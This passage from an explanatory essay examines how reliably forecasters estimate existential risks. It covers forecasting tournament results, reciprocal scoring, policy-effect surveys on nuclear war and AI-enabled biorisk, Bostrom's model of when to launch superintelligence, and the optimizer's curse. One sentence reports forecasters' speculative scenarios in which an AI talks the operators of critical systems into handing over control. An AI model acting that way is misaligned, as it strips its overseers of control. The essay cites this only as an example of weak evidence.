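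However, forecasters in those tournaments looked only about 76 days ahead on average. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis finding that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, become less accurate as the period gets longer. It is unclear how much skill remains after decades. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that Tetlock's study of political experts had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years, though smaller exercises alongside it asked for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead. The same work suggests that the best long-range questions are about things that change slowly and rarely, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Such questions would also suit a test of rare-event forecasts.

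### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, answers were available for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.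 Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This limits what we can learn from the comparison about forecasting extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would forecast humanity's survival every year and be right whenever anyone was alive to check.

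The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

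AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' log score is −3.8 and the experts' is −2.5. The result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, because they gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI models were improving, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one large surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites similar evidence from before 2025, in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress on AI tests.

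The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters were more accurate here because they expected less change, but they also expected less change in AI, where that made their forecasts less accurate.

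The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that the more accurate participants would lean towards one view of the long-term risks. A strong relationship would probably have shown up among this many people, but the study could easily have missed a weaker one, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of an individual's skill.

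A participant surprised by the olympiad result might reasonably raise her estimate of the risk from AI, because the result suggests less time to prepare. Or she might think the danger never depended mainly on speed. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

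### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its extinction questions, a method that doesn't require knowing the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to study the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same and report what she finds.

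Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that took little thought. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and winning a prize if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, none of them gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that the same modelling would lead them to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

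A forecaster may also leave out something she knows if she thinks the other group doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5 per cent. Sharing information works better for facts than for unusual judgements, which other people may hear and still reject.

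To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The median participant was more accurate than the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations in the first group, 0.52 in the second and 0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against the facts.

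The method worked about as well as ordinary scoring on short-term questions, but the test conditions were favourable. The superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, so the participants were predicting the answers of people who had a reason to be accurate. On extinction questions, nobody in either group can earn anything for accuracy against the real outcome.

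Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that reciprocal scoring assumes forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and have no easier way to predict each other's answers. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk, especially now that anyone can look up the medians from the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who estimates the risk at 5 per cent, but expects everyone else to start from the published 0.38 per cent, will score better by answering about 0.4 per cent. Forecasts in later tournaments might therefore converge even if forecasters have learned nothing more about the risk.

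The 2022 participants had no such published figure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors gave 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth gave 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. This suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better and still judged the risk to be low.

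A simpler explanation is that many people assume others think roughly as they do, and so predict well when their own view is close to the typical one. Someone who believed 0.01 per cent and expected others to agree would miss the two groups' medians of 1 and 6 per cent by at most 6 percentage points, while someone who believed 32 per cent would miss by at least 26. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, low estimates would tend to go with good predictions even if nobody understood anyone else's arguments.

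In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still defend the method for questions that are hard to score in the usual way. They think that even if it improves judgement only a little, and only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be very large.

### How finely people can forecast

A forecaster whose 3 per cent nobody can check could say "unlikely" instead. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy such vagueness loses on questions that can be checked. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions in the same intelligence-agency tournaments. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bins roughly match the list of phrases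 that American intelligence analysts use, three match "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, and two match statements that something will or won't happen. The table shows how much worse the median score became.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

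The superforecasters' losses look especially large partly because their scores were already so good that a small absolute change is a large percentage change. But the losses were consistent, and Friedman and colleagues found that they did not depend on questions with very short deadlines. An hour's training in probability increased the number of distinctions people could usefully make.

This is good evidence against replacing skilled forecasters' numbers with vague words, but much weaker evidence for fine distinctions between extinction risks. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal probability bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI and Carlsmith's original 5 per cent would all fall into the lowest bin.

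Equal bins are a crude measure near zero, so Friedman and colleagues also looked separately at forecasts below about 14 per cent. Rounding these to the middle of the range made the median score of superforecasters 32 per cent worse, so superforecasters could evidently tell a 2 per cent chance from a 7 per cent one. For all forecasters together, the same rounding slightly improved the median score. This suggests that ordinary forecasters were sometimes too confident that an event wouldn't happen, which is the opposite of the error Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

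The study did not test the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and it had no forecasts covering several years, so it cannot justify a choice between the tiny figures that some superforecasters gave for AI. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposes measuring how well each person handles small probabilities and giving less weight to those who handle them badly. The 300-question test would be one way to measure this.

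### A reply from Metaculus

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024). She argues that people who refuse to give numbers are still making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that work across "a range of possible estimates of AI risk", and she asks what range they have in mind. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much.

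She also thinks that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its exact level is not. On Metaculus, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good case for forecasting wars, which build up through troop movements that anyone can follow. It helps less with AI unless people agree on the equivalent warning signs.

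Hickman suggests testing this skill by scoring people on AI questions with nearer deadlines. She argues that if the pace of progress repeatedly surprises someone, we should perhaps trust them less when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them, but they worry that milestones which are easy to score often mean little. Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem.

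Explicit numbers also make it possible to check whether a person's forecasts are consistent, even without a track record. One of Hickman's examples shows this, though she intended it to illustrate a different use. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1 per cent chance of a one in a thousand risk contributes 1 in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the person's stated total. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

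## Estimates of how much an action would change the odds

A government choosing between policies needs to know how much each one would change the chance of a catastrophe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the hawks favoured the course that seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, and the doves favoured the course that made nuclear war least likely. Both groups were comparing conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an outcome is if a particular event happens or a policy is adopted. Kennedy's estimate of the overall odds of war, between one in three and even, would not have helped either group choose between a blockade and an air strike.

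The effect of an action is the chance of catastrophe without it minus the chance with it, and an overall p(doom) is not enough to calculate this difference. Suppose a billion dollars would cut one risk from 20 to 19.9 per cent, or another from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Spending the money on the second, much smaller risk would remove five times as many percentage points. Similarly, a person might have a p(doom) of 50 per cent because she thinks nothing can be done, or because she knows of a cheap remedy and expects governments to ignore it. The allocation rule of Elga and colleagues requires an estimate of addressability for the same reason.

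### The baseline problem

An overall estimate of risk is an average of the forecasts with and without the action, weighted by how likely the action is. Suppose a danger has a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if governments ignore it and a 10 per cent chance if they respond, and there is a 90 per cent chance that they will respond. The overall risk is 14 per cent. Measured against that figure, the response seems to reduce the risk by only 4 percentage points, but it reduces it by 40 compared with doing nothing. The overall figure is low because governments will probably respond, so it doesn't show that they can relax. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 has this problem, since he would have said about 1 in 3 under "business as usual".

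For some risks, the baseline without any action is fairly clear. If nobody had ever searched for asteroids, the risk would be the long-run average rate of impacts. For AI, "no mitigation" is hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions is safety work, but a company that stopped all such work would have little to sell. "No mitigation" could instead mean no safety work beyond what customers demand, no regulation, or no research on dangers that have not yet appeared. Each gives a different baseline, and people who quote a p(doom) seldom say which responses they have assumed.

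### Six policies against nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, tried to measure the effects of policies directly. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024. The researchers defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5 per cent, the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public at 10 per cent.

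Respondents to the second questionnaire estimated how each of six general policies would change the forecast. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, both as things stood and if a non-profit group had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. The table gives the medians. Figures in brackets are the chances of adoption with the $500 million.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
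|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% (25%) | 10% (18%) |
| Reviews by each state of how it might launch by accident | 20% | 10% | 15% (30%) | 7% (10%) |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% (30%) | 9% (12%) |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% (7%) |
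| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% (20%) | 4% (5%) |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% (6.5%) | 5% (9%) |
| **All six together** | **50%** | **42%** | – | – |

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause. If Russia and the United States signed an arms treaty, a forecaster might lower her estimate of the risk because there would be fewer weapons, or because the signing showed that relations had already improved. Only the first is an effect of the treaty. It is hard to know how well participants separated the two.

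Participants agreed much more about proportions than about percentage points. The middle half of the experts thought the full package would cut the risk by between 31 and 80 per cent, less than a threefold range. In percentage points, their answers ran from 0.18 to 5, a 28-fold range, mostly because they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to begin with. Readers can apply the proportion to their own estimate of the risk, but the proportion alone isn't enough to decide whether the policies are worth their cost.

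The baseline problem is minor here because the crisis network is unlikely to be adopted. The experts' 5 per cent estimate already includes a 15 per cent chance that the network will exist. If adoption is unrelated to the other causes of war, a 25 per cent cut from that estimate equals a cut of about 28 per cent from the risk in a world without the network.

A few people thought some policies would raise the risk. Eight per cent of the experts and 11 per cent of the superforecasters expected this if the president lost sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because the United States would react more slowly in a crisis and its threats would be less credible.

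Nobody will be able to check most of these answers. By 2045 the world will either have had a nuclear catastrophe or not, and if governments have built the network, we won't see what would have happened without it. The researchers included some questions with answers due in 2026 and used reciprocal scoring for others. These may show who is good at forecasting events or other people's opinions, which is a different skill from judging a policy's effects. The sample also had very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Experts who have spent their careers on nuclear policy may have more faith in it than outsiders do, which could explain why they expected larger effects than the superforecasters did.

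### AI and human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that somebody would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that large language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

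The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Safeguards that cancelled the whole effect of the new abilities would make the annual risk 1.2 percentage points lower than it would be without safeguards. But the risk would still be 0.3 per cent, the same as before the new abilities, so someone comparing the years before and after would think the safeguards had achieved nothing.

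One link in this chain can be tested by experiment. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models makes people better at laboratory work. The trial compared similar groups with and without the models, a comparison that is missing for nuclear policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

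The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found that models made people five times better at the work, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The trial can't test that predicted increase in risk, which depends on how many people want to start an epidemic and what else stops them. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the results, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, so the evidence doesn't explain all of the agreement.

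### Finding the events that would change a forecast

It is often unclear which near-term events people should forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would most change estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each which events would raise or lower their estimate and by how much. Each person's answers form a tree, in which one event changes the chance of the next and eventually the chance of extinction. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and gave them to eight superforecasters.

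They scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much learning the answer should change a forecast on average. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. An event with a 10 per cent chance of happening would raise this to 12 per cent if it happened and lower it to 2 per cent if it didn't, so the average change is 1.8 percentage points. Another event might raise the estimate to 60 per cent, but if it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average change is about 0.1 points. The first event is therefore better to watch for, even though the second would be far more alarming.

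McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions produced with their method with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. Knowing the answer to their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, would resolve about 6 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with less than 0.3 per cent for the best question from the websites.

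These results come from only eight forecasters, who made some of their judgements in under a minute. The experts found it more informative to ask whether anyone had managed to align an advanced system, while the superforecasters preferred questions about visible harm. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100, now lets anyone answer four of the most informative questions and give a probability of extinction for each possible answer.

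A conditional tree can help people decide what to watch, but it doesn't identify what to change, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal. The third most informative question was about revenue from deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. High revenue may be a sign that AI is advancing quickly, but taxing that revenue wouldn't necessarily make extinction less likely.

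### The cost of removing a percentage point of risk

Someone with a limited budget also needs to know how much it costs to reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues did not calculate this, but their medians for the crisis network include most of the numbers needed to do so.

| Input | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Proportion of that risk the network removes | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
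| Added chance of adoption from $500 million | 10 points | 8 points | 1.25 |
| **Cost per percentage point of risk removed** | **$4 billion** | **$42 billion** | **10** |

On the experts' figures, the network would cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points, and spending $500 million would raise the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction is therefore 0.125 points, at a cost of $4 billion per point. The superforecasters' figures give a cost per point ten times higher, mostly because they think a catastrophe is less likely. For the reviews of accidental launch, the cost per point is $3.3 billion on the experts' figures and $167 billion on the superforecasters'. Disagreement about how much money would help adoption contributes as much to that 50-fold gap as disagreement about the initial risk.

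The results also depend on which median one uses. The experts' median chance of adoption rises from 15 to 25 per cent with funding, an increase of two-thirds. But the median of the increases that individual experts gave is only 40 per cent. Using that figure raises the experts' cost for the network from $4 billion to $6.7 billion, even though the individual estimates are the same.

For some decisions, even a tenfold disagreement doesn't matter. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by one percentage point prevents at least 100,000 expected deaths, so the network would cost at most $40,000 per life saved on the experts' figures and about $420,000 on the superforecasters'. Rich countries routinely spend millions of dollars to save one life, so either group's figures would justify the campaign. A charity that could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each would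 need other reasons to fund it.

These costs are for preventing a nuclear catastrophe, and few such catastrophes would be existential. The cost of removing existential risk is this cost divided by the chance that a nuclear catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential. If that chance is 1 in 100, the experts' $4 billion becomes $400 billion per percentage point. If it is 1 in 1,000, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed for extinction, the cost becomes $4 trillion. The survey contains no estimate of this chance, which could easily be wrong by more than all the other inputs combined.

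### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Delaying a dangerous technology reduces risk only if people use the time to make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without superintelligence everyone now living will die anyway, mostly of age-related illness.

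He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would end ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer average life whenever the chance of failure is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

Waiting becomes worthwhile if the risk falls over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of failure today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The delay that gives the longest average life is

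t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Put another way, people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Above that level, another year of safety work improves their prospects by more than the chance of dying in that year reduces them. The table gives this threshold and some of Bostrom's best delays. The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10 per cent takes a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent.

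| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

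People who put the risk at 50 per cent could therefore recommend no delay if they expect it to fall by 1 per cent a year, nine years if they expect 10 per cent, or four years if they expect 50 per cent. Waiting isn't worthwhile if progress is very slow, and it needn't last long if progress is very fast. A p(doom) gives only the starting risk, and the surveys and tournaments that produce these figures have not measured how fast it would fall.

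Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. Discounting treats each future year as worth slightly less than the one before, which makes a very long life less attractive. If life after launch is also better than life today, people lose more by waiting. The table shows the best delay in three cases.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 50% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
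|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11 years | 76 years |
| Discount, and life twice as good after launch | 1.9 years | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Discount, and life ten times as good after launch | 1.5 years | 4.1 years | 3 months |
| Discount, life twice as good, and some aversion to risk | 2.3 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

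His advice changes little when safety work is quick. But when the risk is high and falls slowly, as many of those most worried about AI believe, the best delay ranges from three months to 76 years, depending on preferences that nobody has measured well.

In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. From this he derives the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But the best pauses in his table mostly reflect the lengths he chose for these stages. In 32 of the 44 cases where some pause is best, the pause ends exactly when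 one of the stages ends. The argument for pausing late is plausible, but the model provides little independent support for a specific length, such as 1.3 years.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and considers mainly their own wellbeing. Many people care about future generations, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, where he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and told critics that he would not endorse this way of counting as his overall view.

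The best delay depends heavily on whom we count. If the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, as under maxipok, the relevant risk of waiting a year is that of an existential catastrophe from other causes, about 0.1 per cent on Ord's figures, rather than each person's 2.5 per cent chance of dying. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch would end the other dangers, the best delay grows from eight months to about 29 years.

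Both answers assume that the risk keeps falling during the delay. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could fail to reduce it. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or faster computers might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt. Estimating the rate of safety progress therefore depends partly on forecasting politics. If a badly run pause brought no safety progress, launching at once would be best under Bostrom's model for any risk below 97 per cent, while under a model that counts only humanity's survival, it would be best never to launch unless other dangers were likely to destroy humanity anyway.

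## How exact-looking numbers distort priorities

Prioritizing dangers in order of their probability can mislead even if every calculation is correct, because some of the probabilities may have far better evidence behind them than others. This approach is tempting when nobody has estimated what each policy would achieve.

### Measurements and guesses in one column

Ord's table gives 1 in a million for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI in the same format. The asteroid figure starts from observed impacts and known orbits. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions about physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

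The closest equivalent for AI is much weaker. Some researchers predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by guessing how many computations a brain performs and assuming that the AI must perform about as many. Even if they are right, their prediction does not help estimate the chance that people will lose control of such an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the reasons forecasters gave for their answers in the 2022 tournament were mostly speculation. For example, an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or it might instead look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

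The middle half of the AI experts in that tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, AI would be well above every other danger in Ord's table. At 0.25 per cent, it would be close to his figures for nuclear war and climate change. The weakness of the evidence therefore matters when comparing AI with those two dangers, but not when comparing it with asteroids, because even 0.25 per cent is 2,500 times Ord's asteroid figure.

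A guessed risk of 1 per cent can be as important as a measured one. The average is the right basis for insurance today, as it is for the house that a careless electrician may have wired. But research is more likely to change the guess than the measurement, which is a reason to be careful about irreversible commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. They think AI forecasts do badly on two of the three aspects of confidence in that work: how sound the evidence is and how much reasonable people disagree.

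### The optimiser's curse

Errors in a set of estimates also tend to exaggerate the highest one. A student's best mark in ten exams probably overstates her ability, even if every exam was fair. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who evaluates several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value will likewise tend to overestimate it.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for students. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Option *c* has the highest estimate, and option *b* is truly the best. Then

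V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than *b*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression is zero on average. So the chosen option's average error can't be negative, and it is positive if errors sometimes change which option ranks first.

Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Errors in estimates of existential risk are usually multiplicative, so it makes sense to measure them in orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the highest of ten estimates is typically too high by a factor of about 35 (10^1.54). The table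 applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Number of equal risks | Typical error: factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 times too high | 3.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 14 | 210 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 35 | 1,200 |

These figures can't be used directly to correct Ord's table, because they assume equal risks, which is the worst case. If one risk is far larger than the rest, it will usually rank first even without being overestimated, so the exaggeration is smaller. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of their numbers for unequal options but not this pattern.

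Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an overestimated option is chosen. If the errors always match, the chance is only 50 per cent, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. A forecaster who is too gloomy about governments will probably overestimate the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. This inflates the total risk but does little to push any one danger to the top of the ranking.

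Many people's rankings also put AI first, whereas independent errors would put different dangers first in different lists. But the people who make these lists read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The curse may also apply to someone who has only ever estimated the risk from AI. People ask for that estimate, rather than one about supervolcanoes, partly because earlier rankings put AI first.

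### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the risk one would have expected before the analysis. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior. When risks are measured in orders of magnitude, the weight on the estimate is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of true risks around the prior and σ is the typical error of the estimate.

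This matters most when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the option with the highest estimate may then predictably be the wrong choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that people who compare charitable causes face this problem, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

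Suppose a typical threat has a risk of 1 in 10,000, and true risks are usually within a factor of ten of that. An analyst then estimates the risks of two threats, one speculative and one well studied.

| | Speculative threat | Well-studied threat |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Typical error | Factor of 100 | Factor of 3 |
| Weight on the estimate | 20% | 81% |
| Corrected median | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
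| **Corrected average** | **1 in 300** | **1 in 900** |

Before the correction, the speculative threat looked a hundred times more dangerous than the other. After it, the speculative threat's median risk is 1 in 2,500, slightly lower than the other threat's. The true risk is as likely to be above that median as below it. But the average is still three times as high as the other threat's, because the large uncertainty leaves a small chance that the risk is very high. The average is the right number for a bet, as in the game with the biased coin, so the correction cuts the speculative estimate by a factor of about 30 but does not reverse the priority.

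Ben-Haim objects to this remedy because somebody has to supply the prior. If a typical threat had a risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the corrected average for the speculative threat would be about 1 in 50. Nobody has a sample of known extinction risks to determine which prior is right.

People can also mistakenly correct an estimate twice. Smith and Winkler show that the optimizer's curse disappears if people choose by the corrected averages. Ord's 1 in 10 needs no further reduction if he started from a sensible prior and moved only as far as the evidence justified, but his readers can't easily check whether he did.

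### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The usual way to turn probabilities into priorities is to multiply each probability by what is at stake, so a 10 per cent chance of losing something counts as a tenth of the loss. This method can fail badly when the stakes are almost unlimited, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare the result to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss.

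A hypothetical project costs $1 million and has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction. If preventing extinction would allow ten million billion people to live in the future, the project saves 10,000 lives on average, or one for every $100. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 looks poor in comparison. But if the project's chance of success is really one in 100 trillion, it spends $10,000 for each life saved, and the charity is better. The choice depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can tell apart, since even a well-designed test of forecasters would struggle to check probabilities below about 1 in 1,000.

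The project might also cause extinction, perhaps by giving somebody a dangerous idea. If that chance is equal to the tiny chance that the project prevents extinction, the expected gain vanishes. Philosophers make a similar objection to Pascal's wager, which doesn't consider a god that punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

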